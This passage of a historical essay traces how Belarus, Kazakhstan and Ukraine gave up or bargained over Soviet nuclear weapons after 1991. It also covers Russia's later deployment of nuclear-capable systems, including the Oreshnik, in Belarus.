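Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency in 1994 on a promise of closer ties with Russia. By July 1995 the withdrawal was behind the original schedule, with 18 SS-25s still in Belarus and a year left to remove them. On a visit to the division at Lida, Lukashenka announced that he was suspending the withdrawal. He called his predecessors' decision to send the missiles away a political mistake, arguing that Belarus and Russia would soon unite. According to the Arms Control Association, he also threatened twice to keep some of the weapons if NATO put nuclear weapons in Poland.

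The missiles had been under Russian jurisdiction for three years, and Lukashenka did not claim them for Belarus. He could delay their removal only because they were on Belarusian territory. Grachev, the Russian defense minister, came to Minsk on 9 December 1995 to settle the matter and promised closer defense cooperation. The transfers resumed after another delay, and the last missile left in November 1996.

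Budjeryn attributes the resumption to Moscow's intervention, while the Arms Control Association writes that a constitutional crisis in November 1996 compelled Lukashenka to finish the transfers. Both may be right, since he was in open conflict with his parliament that month and could hardly risk a quarrel with Russia as well, though this link is only an inference. By then his relations with the United States had also worsened, and Washington had obligated only $77 million of the $120 million in disarmament aid available to Belarus.

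### The return of Russian nuclear weapons

The Belarusian constitution of 1994 repeated the goals of a nuclear-free territory and a neutral state. Lukashenka removed both through a referendum on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory. In March 2023 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. The two governments agreed that year to store nuclear munitions there, according to *Nuclear force exercises in Russia and Belarus* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The Belarusian army could deliver them with two systems, the Iskander-M short-range missile and the Su-25 attack aircraft.

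In March 2023 Lukashenka also spoke of hosting Russian strategic missiles. The next month, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Plans to Turn Belarus Into Launching Pad for Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missiles*, Belarusian troops began to restore Soviet-era launch sites for the Topol missile (SS-25 to NATO) in the Brest region.

It is still uncertain whether Russia keeps any warheads in Belarus. iSANS's *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2*, a study of official statements on the subject, found no evidence of nuclear weapons there. If warheads are stored in Belarus, one probable site is an ammunition depot near Asipovichy. The depot is 7.5 miles from the base of the 465th Missile Brigade, the Belarusian unit that took part in a joint nuclear exercise in May 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Held Major Nuclear Drill*.

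During that exercise, the Russian defense ministry announced that it had delivered nuclear munitions to field storage sites in Belarus, as Reuters reported in *Russia delivers nuclear munitions in Belarus as part of nuclear drills* (2026). The chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, also spoke of delivering nuclear munitions to Russian and Belarusian units. Taken literally, these statements mean that live warheads were in Belarus for at least part of May, but OSW concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the troops had used real warheads or dummies, or whether any weapons had crossed the border. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Lida Shuffle* (2026) found nothing nuclear about the exercise's Su-25 flights except that the planes can carry nuclear bombs.

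Russia controls any warheads in Belarus. As in Soviet times, the 12th Main Directorate transports and guards them and fits them to the missiles. Belarusian crews operate the Iskander launchers, but they would probably take custody of a warhead only after it was on a launcher and the order to prepare for firing had come. Storing warheads under Russian guard doesn't break the NPT's ban on transferring control of nuclear weapons, but giving one to a Belarusian crew would be much harder to defend.

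The newest deployment is the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. On 18 December 2025 Lukashenka announced that the system had arrived the day before and was going on combat duty. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, used satellite images to identify the likely site, the former Krichev-6 airfield, five kilometers from the Russian border. But *Oreshnik in Belarus* (2025), published the same month, warned that evidence of preparations did not prove the missile was operational.

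Taranov (2026) reports in *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control* that a colonel at the Belarusian military academy said a first battalion with three launchers was on duty, with plans for up to ten. Taranov found no launchers in the video from Krichev-6, although other news reports described Russian footage of mobile launchers on forest roads. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that units of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, were in Belarus. Belarus Partisan's chronology of the claims, *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026), includes no separate confirmation of this.

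The evidence that Russia commands the Oreshnik is clearer. Taranov places the battalion under Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, with Belarusians probably doing support and security work. A Russian lieutenant colonel presided over the ceremony that put the battalion on duty. When the Belarusian defense minister claimed that Belarus would choose targets independently, the Russian state news agency TASS withdrew the statement as "erroneous". Lithuania's intelligence service, the VSD, also judges that Russia will keep full control and gain another way to pressure Minsk.

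In November 2026 a French interviewer asked Lukashenka about a compromise in which Russia would withdraw its nuclear-capable missiles from Belarus. He did not rule it out and said he would back any solution that brought peace, as SB News reported in *Lukashenko on possible compromises during talks*. But the missiles are Russian, so Moscow would have to agree to remove them.

### Semipalatinsk and the argument from 1949

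The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device at the Semipalatinsk test range in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. By 1989 it had carried out some 456 tests there, 116 of them above ground. The damage to people and land led to a protest movement in 1989, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov. With Moscow's agreement, President Nazarbayev closed the range by decree on 29 August 1991, the anniversary of the first test.

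The movement did not give Kazakhstan an anti-nuclear foreign policy. The Chernobyl campaigners in Belarus had opposed the Soviet authorities, whereas Suleimenov was close to Nazarbayev, who wanted to preserve the union. Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence, on 16 December 1991, and it had taken no position on nuclear weapons before then. Nazarbayev worried mainly that Russia would take over institutions that had belonged to all the republics. In November 1991 he said that Kazakhstan did not seek to be a nuclear power but would not become a "nuclear hostage" of Russia, and he proposed dual control of the weapons.

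That December he privately assured Baker that Kazakhstan would disarm and join the NPT. In return he asked for American support in joining the United Nations and the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. After meeting Baker, however, he told reporters that Kazakhstan would remain a nuclear state as long as Russia did. The United States recognized Kazakhstan on 25 December without receiving an official promise to disarm.

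In January 1992 the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, asked whether Kazakhstan meant to join the NPT. Nazarbayev said that of course it would, as a nuclear state, because the first test on its territory had been in 1949. He was referring to the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which had a cutoff date of 1 January 1967. In a memorandum of 9 April, Kazakhstan's foreign ministry argued that the country met this definition because it was a successor of the Soviet Union and weapons had been on its soil long before the cutoff date. The ministry added that Kazakhstan would hold this status only temporarily, because it intended to become a nuclear-free zone.

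This claim was the boldest that any host state made on the basis of location, but it does not fit the treaty. The definition depends on which state made and exploded the device, not where it exploded. France tested bombs in Algeria before 1967 and Britain tested them in Australia, but neither Algeria nor Australia became a nuclear-weapon state. Nazarbayev also argued that Kazakhstan had helped to make weapons components. That argument is more relevant to the definition, but Kazakhstan did this work as part of the Soviet Union, and other governments had already accepted Russia in the Soviet Union's place under the treaty. If being a Soviet successor were enough, Ukraine and Belarus would also have qualified.

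The memorandum justified the claim on the grounds that nuclear status would give Kazakhstan "powerful leverages over global processes" and help it secure its interests as a sovereign state. Budjeryn also suspects that Nazarbayev wanted to postpone a final decision and hold Washington's attention.

### The visit to Washington, May 1992

Baker telephoned Nazarbayev on 16 April and told him that the NPT did not allow for a temporary nuclear state. At the end of the month Nazarbayev tried to get the NPT commitment removed from the START protocol, arguing that the two treaties dealt with different subjects, but the United States kept it in.

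Nazarbayev's position changed on 15 May, when Kazakhstan joined Russia and several other republics in the Tashkent Collective Security Treaty. The next day he wrote to President Bush that the treaty improved Kazakhstan's security and that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. But he proposed that the missiles stay in Kazakhstan under Russian control, and he brought an officer of the Russian General Staff to Washington on 18 May to help explain the idea. The table shows what he had asked for that spring and what he got.

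| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognition as a temporary nuclear state | None; the NPT has no such category |
| A promise of immediate American help if another state attacked or threatened Kazakhstan | Only the assurances that every non-nuclear NPT member receives |
| An NPT commitment separate from START | None; it stayed in the Lisbon Protocol |
| Russian-controlled missiles remaining in Kazakhstan | None; all had to leave |
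| American investment | A deal with the oil company Chevron, final in April 1993 |

The United States could not object to the Russian-controlled missiles on legal grounds, since the arrangement would have been compatible with the NPT and the United States itself kept nuclear weapons on its allies' territory. But the Bush administration wanted to get the weapons out while it still had a good chance of doing so. It was also uneasy about press reports that Kazakhstan had sold nuclear components to Iran. Kazakhstan denied the reports, though Nazarbayev later admitted that visitors from Iran and some Arab states had shown interest in the missiles.

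Chevron was proposing to invest $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz oil field by the Caspian Sea, and that agreement was also to be signed during the visit. Nazarbayev therefore had a good deal to lose from a quarrel over missiles he could not use. He signed Kazakhstan's disarmament letter for the Lisbon Protocol. On 19 May he told Bush that he wanted American companies to invest in Kazakhstan and the American military to train his forces.

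### Ratification and removal

Some people in Kazakhstan saw the agreement as a surrender. Nationalists protested outside the parliament, and a former foreign minister, Mikhail Isinaliev, had begged Nazarbayev before the trip not to give in. Nazarbayev answered that the Tashkent treaty, with Russia's nuclear protection, was Kazakhstan's best guarantee. His government also released secret documents on the effects of the Semipalatinsk tests. On 2 July 1992 the parliament ratified START, before any other signatory of the Lisbon Protocol.

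Kazakhstan's government waited much longer to join the NPT because it wanted to receive any concessions that Ukraine might win. Parliament approved accession on 13 December 1993, with one vote against, during a visit by US Vice President Al Gore. Kazakhstan submitted its accession documents on 14 February 1994, and the last strategic weapon had left for Russia by 24 April 1995. The United States provided extensive technical and financial help.

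### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan also had highly enriched uranium (HEU) unrelated to the missiles on its territory. It was at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, left over from a Soviet program to make fuel for submarine reactors. The Kazakh government told American officials about it in 1993, and the two governments agreed to move it to the United States in a secret operation called Project Sapphire.

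An American team of about thirty people flew in during October 1994 and spent roughly six weeks repacking the material into some 450 shipping containers. Air Force C-5 transport planes then flew it to Delaware, and trucks took it to the government's uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The United States compensated Kazakhstan with money and aid that later accounts usually value at about $25 million.

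Later technical accounts put the shipment at 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, within a larger mass of alloys and other materials. The US government's figure of about 600 kilograms, given when it announced the operation on 23 November 1994, is a better round number than Budjeryn's 500, which may come from loose descriptions of the shipment as half a ton.

### Could they have kept the weapons, and did they want to?

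Neither state could have fired its missiles without Moscow's codes, and Kazakhstan lacked most of the industry needed to replace the Soviet system. It mined uranium and made reactor fuel, but could not enrich uranium or build missiles or bombers. Most officers in its missile and bomber units were Slavs, and the new government could not count on their loyalty. The SS-18s had targets in the United States, the country whose friendship Nazarbayev most wanted, and Kazakhstan could hardly have retargeted them without a missile industry. Kazakhstan did have enough uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk for perhaps twenty bombs, and this uranium needed no further enrichment, but the country would still have had to design and build the bombs.

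Even so, Nazarbayev in 1992 and Lukashenka in 1995 both bargained with missiles they couldn't fire, and Ukraine held out much longer than Kazakhstan. Lack of means therefore explains why neither country became a nuclear power, but not why Belarus demanded no compensation or why Kazakhstan settled so early.

The better explanation for Belarus's disarmament is that its leaders did not want the weapons. They had said so before independence, and they held to that position when they might have asked for something in return. Chernobyl was clearly a large part of the reason, though Kazakhstan had suffered from nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk and still claimed nuclear status. Some Belarusian leaders did not share this aversion. The old guard in 1993 and Lukashenka in 1995 were happy to have nuclear weapons in Belarus as long as they were Russian.

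Kazakhstan's leaders valued the weapons mainly for what they could gain from them. *The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn 2016), a doctoral dissertation on the three host states, traces Kazakhstan's claims to a wish to preserve the common post-Soviet military space. It also argues that the NPT shaped the outcome, because the treaty recognized only nuclear and non-nuclear states and put the burden of proof on the newcomers. Baker's telephone call supports this argument, since he used the treaty to reject temporary status. But it is hard to know how much the treaty mattered to Nazarbayev compared with the Chevron investment and the new alliance with Russia.

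Belarus received aid that it had not made a condition of giving up its missiles. Kazakhstan sought an American defense commitment but got investment and ordinary assurances. The Budapest memoranda later put such assurances in writing for both states. At different times, the presidents of both countries proposed that Russian missiles stay on their territory under Russian command. The United States refused this to Kazakhstan in 1992, and Russia took the last missiles back from Belarus in 1996. By 2023, however, Russia wanted nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Lukashenka was willing to have them.

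## Ukraine: the claim to own the warheads and the deal for their removal

Ukraine promised to be free of nuclear weapons in July 1990, more than a year before independence, and the last warheads left its territory in 1996. Between those dates, it claimed to own the warheads. The politicians who made this claim wanted Ukraine to be recognized as Russia's equal among the Soviet successors and paid for valuable property. Few of them wanted to fire the missiles, and the claim gave Ukraine no means of doing so. Ukraine received payment in reactor fuel and canceled debt, but Russia never conceded that the warheads had been Ukrainian.

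### Second thoughts about a non-nuclear state

On 16 July 1990 the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, adopted a declaration of sovereignty. In Article IX, Ukraine announced that it intended to become a neutral state that would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Ivan Drach, a leader of the Rukh party, proposed the clause and later recalled the "Chernobyl mood" of the time. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the declaration, favoured the clause because he thought any nuclear force in Ukraine would depend on Russian technology and control systems, which would keep the country from ever being fully independent.

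The coup of August 1991 made this position harder to hold. The plotters sent the commander of the Soviet ground forces to Kyiv with an ultimatum to Ukraine's leaders to obey the new regime or face the army. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993) traces the country's second thoughts to that threat. Budjeryn puts more weight on Yeltsin's suggestion a few weeks later that all Soviet nuclear weapons should go to Russia, which prompted Chornovil to reply that Ukraine was a rightful heir to them. The coup had shown how defenseless Ukraine was without an army, and Yeltsin's suggestion raised the question of whether Russia would treat it as an equal.

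Chornovil thought having the weapons, and intending to give them up, would help Ukraine build its own armed forces and win recognition abroad. He was wrong about recognition, because the United States withheld it until the republics agreed on unified control. The Rada restated its non-nuclear aim on 24 October 1991, and in December Kravchuk accepted the CIS deadlines for removing the weapons.

### Oaths, guards and the blocking button

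Kravchuk claimed administrative control over the strategic forces in April 1992. To exercise it, the defense ministry set up a center to oversee everything the nuclear units did except launching. Former Soviet soldiers could swear loyalty to Ukraine, leave the service or go to Russia.

The strategic units took the Ukrainian oath of allegiance one at a time. The bomber units at Uzyn and Pryluky and many of the missile units at Pervomaisk and Khmelnytskyi had taken it by mid-1992, and the guards at the four central warhead stores had done so by mid-1993. The top missile commanders remained under the Soviet oath until early 1994. Budjeryn pieced these dates together largely from interviews, and she warns that the details are sparse.

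American officials were slow to notice the change. Steven Pifer, a diplomat on the American negotiating team, recalls in *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) that until the autumn of 1993 his colleagues assumed Russian troops guarded the warhead bunkers and Ukrainians manned only an outer ring. Ukrainian officials then told them that the only Russian servicemen in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Ukrainian troops therefore had sole custody of the spare missile warheads and the nuclear charges for the bombers' cruise missiles. The Russian military knew this and was not very worried, since its officers had served alongside the Ukrainian officers and trusted them. It had still removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

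Custody did not allow Ukraine to block a launch ordered by Moscow. In April 1992 the Rada called for "technical means" to ensure that nobody used the strategic weapons from Ukrainian territory. The director of the guidance firm Khartron advised that engineers could not install a button to block launches without Russia's agreement, because it would have had to work inside a command network that Moscow ran and issued the codes for. Russia had little reason to agree, because the button would have given Ukraine a veto over part of the Russian deterrent.

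Pifer reports that both governments publicly described a later arrangement under which missiles in Ukraine could be launched only on orders from both the Russian missile headquarters and the Ukrainian president. A participant in the negotiations remembered President Kravchuk holding out an envelope and explaining that it contained the launch authorization codes. The arrangement was probably a rule for the crews rather than a technical barrier to launch. Crews under a Ukrainian oath could refuse an order that Kravchuk had not confirmed, but the Soviet system had also allowed Moscow to fire land-based missiles without the crews.

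### What Ukraine meant by ownership

In September 1992 two members of the Rada, Yuri Kostenko and Volodymyr Tolubko, went to Washington to explain why disarmament would take a long time. Kostenko was the environment minister and soon led Ukraine's delegation in the talks with Russia. Tolubko was a retired general who had commanded the missile division at Pervomaisk. They called Ukraine a "temporary nuclear power". Kostenko's conditions for ratifying START were recognition of Ukraine's ownership, American money for the dismantling, the return of the uranium and plutonium in the warheads, and strong security guarantees.

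The foreign ministry made the claim official in a memorandum to foreign embassies on 11 December 1992. It wrote that the Soviet collapse had given Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine "undeniable equal rights" to become nuclear-weapon states. It said Ukraine was choosing not to use this right and had not tried to gain control of any nuclear explosive device, but owned "all components of nuclear warheads" on its soil. Yuri Dubinin, a diplomat who negotiated for Russia, later objected in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* that the ministry had chosen the word "components" to avoid the NPT's term, "nuclear weapons".

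He was probably right about the motive, but the ministry also had a legal argument. It held that a state could own a warhead and still comply with the NPT if it could not use the warhead and did not try to. Budjeryn, in *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*, calls this a new category, legal possession without operational control. It fit neither of the treaty's two classes of member.

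Budjeryn distinguishes two uses of the ownership claim in Kyiv. Kravchuk and the foreign ministry used it to seek compensation, as any owner would for giving up valuable state property, while some senior deputies used it to argue for keeping part of the arsenal. She also argues that the claim began as a demand for equality with Russia and only later became a way to obtain money and guarantees. The dates support her, because Chornovil called Ukraine an heir to the weapons in September 1991, and the Rada did not make guarantees a condition of disarmament until April 1992.

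By 1993 Ukraine's demand for equality with Russia was hard to separate from its demand for payment. On 30 April Yeltsin wrote to Kravchuk that he was willing to discuss compensation for the uranium in the strategic warheads, but only as a gesture of goodwill. Treating the payment as a favor allowed Russia to limit it to those warheads, whereas accepting that the weapons had been Ukraine's would have meant Russia also owed Ukraine something for the tactical warheads that had already left.

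Russian diplomats argued that a state could not own nuclear weapons and also join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. That April, 162 of the Rada's 450 deputies signed a statement arguing that Ukraine could not promise under START to eliminate missiles, bombers and warheads that it did not own. Each side relied on a different treaty. START had made Ukraine a successor to Soviet obligations, while the other NPT members had already accepted Russia in the Soviet Union's place. As Budjeryn points out, nobody disputed Ukraine's right to inherit conventional arms, so it was the NPT that made the nuclear inheritance different.

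In practice, Russia was less strict. It insisted that the warheads were not Ukrainian, but after the joint CIS command failed, it accepted that Ukraine owned the missiles, bombers and bases. This also spared Russia the cost of destroying them. The United States avoided the question of who owned the warheads but insisted that Ukraine was entitled to the economic value of the uranium inside. Ukraine had therefore gained the silos, the missiles and a share in the value of the warheads well before the final deal, because they were on its territory.

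### Three options in Kyiv

Shortly after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran all the ICBMs in Ukraine, spent a day with foreign and defense ministry officials working out what an independent nuclear force would require. Pifer reports their main concerns:

- The warheads needed delicate handling and lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, so many would expire by the end of the 1990s.
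- Ukraine would need a supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion but decays over time.
- It would have to dispose of old warheads and their nuclear material.
- It had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that its warheads would work.
- It would have to build its own system for controlling and launching the missiles.

The officers and officials concluded that the cost would be billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government did not publish the review, and Pifer suspects it did not want to weaken its bargaining position by admitting how hard the weapons would be to keep.

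The foreign ministry favored giving up everything. So did Kravchuk, who had been a senior Communist official during the Chernobyl disaster and disliked nuclear weapons. Ukraine would need Russian specialists to help maintain the warheads until they left, but it would not need new warheads or new targets. The main expense would be destroying the silos, missiles and bombers while the economy was collapsing, and the United States had offered to help pay for that. In February 1993 the ministry compared the alternatives in *Possible Consequences of Alternative Approaches to Implementation of Ukraine's Nuclear Policy*. According to Budjeryn, the ministry warned that if Ukraine kept the weapons, it would be a "violator of the international nonproliferation regime" and a dangerous example to other states. Later that month the foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, sent the Rada a supplement on the considerable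 investment that a Ukrainian missile complex would require. He admitted that the ministry's figures were mostly approximate.

Others wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s for a time. Ukraine had built these missiles, and they were newer than the SS-19s, which came from Russia and depended on Russian plants for maintenance. Dmytro Pavlychko, a poet who chaired the Rada's foreign relations committee, proposed eliminating the SS-19s over seven years and the SS-24s over the next seven, and joining the NPT only after that. In June 1993, Leonid Kuchma, the prime minister and a former director of Pivdenmash, also favored keeping the SS-24s. Kostenko saw them as a political hedge until Ukraine found some other way to protect itself.

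This kind of hedge required Russian help with the 460 warheads, but it did not require retargeting, since its supporters were not planning to fire the missiles at anyone. Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer at the Pivdenne bureau, thought Ukraine could get this help by servicing the SS-18s in Russia in exchange. The trade was plausible, but it would have left the hedge against Russia dependent on Russian technicians. Ukraine would also have lost American aid by keeping the missiles. The United States at first refused to release disarmament money until the Rada had ratified START and approved joining the NPT. It relaxed this condition only in June 1993, when it agreed to start releasing the money once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles.

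Tolubko was one of the very few who openly argued for a lasting deterrent. He wrote in late 1992 that a deterrent would be cheaper than modernizing a large conventional army, and in July 1993 he proposed declaring Ukraine a nuclear state with the SS-24s as its force. This would have carried all the costs in the officers' review. The missiles were aimed at targets in the United States, and Ukraine lacked the data to aim them elsewhere. Moscow and most of European Russia were also too close to hit, because they lay within the missiles' minimum range.

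Tolubko accepted that Ukraine could not afford such a program alone and proposed running the weapons jointly with Russia. He wanted to deter the United States, and warned that Ukraine might otherwise share the fate of "Grenada, Yugoslavia, and Iraq". The foreign ministry replied that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

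The ministry also predicted isolation and sanctions. Ukraine was especially vulnerable because it had hyperinflation and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence. It was also vulnerable because its nuclear power stations ran on Russian fuel. The 1994 agreement linked unimpeded fuel exports to international inspection of all Ukraine's nuclear activities, which a nuclear-armed Ukraine could hardly have accepted.

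### Could Ukraine have kept a deterrent?

The best-known argument for a Ukrainian deterrent came from the American political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993). In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, he argued that Washington should have quietly encouraged one from the day Ukraine declared independence. In his view, Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons, and no other state would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He thought a large conventional army would make war much more likely than a nuclear force would. He also predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons "come what may", and that American pressure to give them up was therefore pointless.

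Steven Miller, a specialist in international security at Harvard, replied in the same journal, *Foreign Affairs*, with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He set out to answer two claims he took seriously: that the weapons would keep the region peaceful and that they would be the ultimate guarantee of Ukraine's security.

One weakness of Mearsheimer's case is that Ukraine would have gained the benefits only once it had a working deterrent. It would have needed time to get past the locks, retarget the missiles and learn to maintain the warheads. Meanwhile it would have faced Russian hostility and Western sanctions, and Russia would have had a reason to act before the deterrent was ready.

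Mearsheimer predicted that Ukraine would keep the weapons, and was proved wrong within a year. He was right that nobody would guarantee its security, and Russia did attack in 2014 and 2022. Those attacks strengthen his case but do not show that a nuclear Ukraine would have been safe. In the 1990s it would have had much less foreign money, worse relations with the West and a quarrel with Moscow over the weapons.

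Researchers who later worked in the archives have questioned whether Ukraine's leaders were thinking about deterrence at all. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that American officials, who were used to treating nuclear weapons as deterrents, assumed that Ukraine saw them the same way. Budjeryn found no sign that Kostenko, Pavlychko or Kuchma regarded the weapons in military terms. All three said Ukraine would eventually disarm.

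Some recent writers disagree with the view that Ukraine had no real choice. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* draws on American, British, German and UN archives to dispute that Ukraine could not have operated the weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* reports on the same research. It recounts that Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister who then led Georgia, told Kravchuk in 1993 that keeping "at least one nuclear missile" would protect Ukraine's independence.

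Pifer's account partly supports them. American officials believed that Ukraine might have the technical ability to take over the launch system, although they thought Russian warnings about this were exaggerated. Ukraine also had physical custody of the warheads and, with enough determination, might have made some of them usable for a few years. Keeping a force beyond the 1990s would have been much harder, because the warheads were wearing out and Ukraine had no industry to replace them. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that people nostalgic for the arsenal overlook how expensive it would have been to keep and the diplomatic and environmental problems it would have caused. Shevardnadze's single missile would have cost less, but Russia could have destroyed one silo in a first strike.

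### The failure at Massandra

Ukraine and Russia first tried to settle the matter without the United States. In early 1993, one working group discussed the schedule for removing the warheads, another discussed compensation, and a third discussed the maintenance of missiles built by one country and now held by the other. The talks stalled because Russia refused to recognize Ukraine as a successor to the Soviet Union in nuclear matters.

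Relations got worse in July. The Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine under which Ukraine had become the owner of nuclear weapons "for historical reasons" but would not use them. The Russian parliament then voted unanimously to declare Sevastopol, the Ukrainian port where the Black Sea Fleet was based, a Russian city. At the end of the month Kravchuk said that START did not cover the 46 SS-24s and that Ukraine would keep them. This contradicted the disarmament letter he had sent President Bush in May 1992.

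The two prime ministers restarted the talks when they met in August, and Dubinin left Kyiv believing he had settled almost everything. Ukraine would send the strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would remove their highly enriched uranium and return an equivalent amount of reactor fuel, minus the cost of the conversion. On 3 September Kravchuk and Yeltsin met at Massandra in Crimea and confirmed these terms. All the warheads were to leave within 24 months after the Rada ratified START. The presidents also announced that Russia would buy Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet by canceling debt.

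The nuclear agreement collapsed over the word "all". The Russian draft referred to all nuclear warheads in Ukraine, while the Ukrainians wanted it to refer only to those covered by START. As Kravchuk read the treaty, the Ukrainian wording left out the SS-24s and their 460 warheads, more than a third of those on Ukraine's ICBMs. Budjeryn writes that the Ukrainians noticed the problem at the signing. According to Pifer, Kravchuk's adviser Anton Buteyko reportedly crossed out "all", and officials from the two countries still disagree about whether he did so before or after the negotiators initialed the text.

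Budjeryn blames a lack of trust on both sides, but the two governments had also not agreed on whether Ukraine would give up its best missiles. Kravchuk faced fierce criticism at home for conceding too much. Dubinin still believed that Russia and Ukraine could have reached a deal alone, while the Ukrainians saw little future in the bilateral talks and turned to Washington. The final agreement kept the fuel formula from these talks.

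### The Rada ratifies with conditions

On 18 November 1993 the Rada approved START and the Lisbon Protocol but rejected the protocol's Article V, which committed Ukraine to join the NPT. Citing the 1983 Vienna Convention on state property, it declared that all property of the nuclear forces in Ukraine, "including nuclear warheads", belonged to the Ukrainian state. The Convention was weak support for this claim because it was not in force and, if the warheads had served the whole union rather than Ukraine in particular, would have given Ukraine only an equitable share of them.

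The deputies also decided that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads. These percentages were apparently Ukraine's proportional share of the cuts that START required of the whole Soviet arsenal. Under the resolution, Ukraine would have eliminated about 80 of its 220 missiles and bombers and kept almost 1,100 strategic warheads, still one of the largest arsenals in the world.

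The Rada made disarmament conditional on security guarantees, foreign money and compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads. US President Bill Clinton telephoned Kravchuk to complain, and the next day Kravchuk said publicly that Ukraine must get rid of the weapons and that he would bring the treaties before a new parliament. According to an American chronology held by the National Security Archive, Ukraine began deactivating SS-24s on 24 November, so the government was taking warheads off the disputed missiles within a week of the vote.

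A former Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer that the resolution had usefully set out what Ukraine needed for a settlement. This may be generous to the deputies, but the final deal addressed most of their conditions. Ukraine received money for dismantling, compensation for both kinds of warheads and political assurances, but it did not get to keep any of the arsenal.

### The Trilateral Statement and the private letters

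Yeltsin had suggested three-way talks to Clinton in July 1993, and diplomats from the three countries first met in London that August. After Massandra the Americans took a more active part. In December senior officials, including Strobe Talbott of the State Department and William Perry of the Pentagon, flew from Moscow to Kyiv with Russian deputy foreign minister Georgiy Mamedov, partly to make sure Ukraine was telling both governments the same thing. The three delegations met in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994 and agreed on almost everything.

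Two points remained unsettled. Russia needed a final date for removing the warheads. Ukraine's chief negotiator, Valeriy Shmarov, could offer 1 June 1996, but not publicly, because the Rada expected Ukraine to have the full seven years allowed by START. Ukraine also insisted on payment for the tactical warheads. Russia was willing to cancel debt for them but did not want to admit it, in case other former republics asked for the same.

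The Americans suggested putting both promises in private letters. Kravchuk would give the date in his, Yeltsin would promise compensation for the tactical warheads, with a figure to follow within four months, and Clinton would acknowledge both letters. When Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January, Kravchuk was having second thoughts, and Clinton warned him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States. The next evening Clinton also had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the text. The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January.

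Budjeryn describes the compensation for the tactical warheads as part of a secret annex and says that it would also come as reactor fuel. Pifer's version is more convincing on this point because he was on the American negotiating team, and the annex was public and does not mention tactical weapons. The table follows Pifer and the annex, with figures from Budjeryn and Atomic Archive for some results.

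| | What the three presidents agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | At least 200 to Russia within ten months; all by 1 June 1996 (private letter) | 60 in March 1994; 307 by July 1994; the last on 31 May 1996 |
| SS-24s | Warheads off all 46 within ten months | Last silo destroyed in October 2001 |
| Reactor fuel | Rods with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months; the rest as the warheads left | Deliveries under way by April 1994 |
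| American advance to Russia | $60 million | Deducted from later payments for Russian uranium |
| Tactical warheads | Compensation, amount to follow (private letter) | $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt canceled |
| American aid for dismantling | At least $175 million | Almost $400 million committed by April 1996 |

The $60 million was an advance on uranium that the United States had agreed to buy from Russia in February 1993. Under the program, known as Megatons to Megawatts, 500 tons of Russian HEU would be diluted for use in power stations. Russia's atomic energy ministry needed the advance because it was too short of cash to start making Ukraine's fuel.

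### What the uranium was worth

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons uranium typically contains about 90 percent, and the fuel for reactors like Ukraine's up to about 4.4 percent. Mixing weapons uranium with natural uranium therefore produces a much larger amount of fuel:

fuel = weapons uranium × (90 − 0.7) ÷ (4.4 − 0.7)

One ton of weapons uranium makes about 24 tons of fuel. The 100 tons in the annex would have required about 4.1 tons of weapons uranium, or roughly 21 kilograms for each of the first 200 warheads. These figures are only illustrative, because the contents of the warheads were secret and the annex does not say that the first fuel deliveries exactly matched the uranium in those warheads.

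Under the American contract, which ended in 2013, the United States paid about $17 billion for the 500 tons, which gives a rough price of $34 million a ton. At that price, the uranium for the first 100 tons of fuel was worth about $140 million, more than twice the American advance. If all 1,900 or so strategic warheads contained similar amounts, their uranium was worth about $1.3 billion. Ukraine received less than the full value because Russia deducted the cost of diluting the uranium and making the fuel rods.

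Budjeryn credits the conversion formula to two officials, Viktor Bar'yakhtar from Ukraine's academy of sciences and Viktor Mikhailov from the Russian nuclear agency. Ukrainian scientists still had their Soviet security clearances and knew how much nuclear material each type of warhead contained, so Ukraine didn't have to trust Russia's account of what it was owed. Some warheads also contained plutonium, but Ukraine got nothing for it because plutonium had no legal commercial value.

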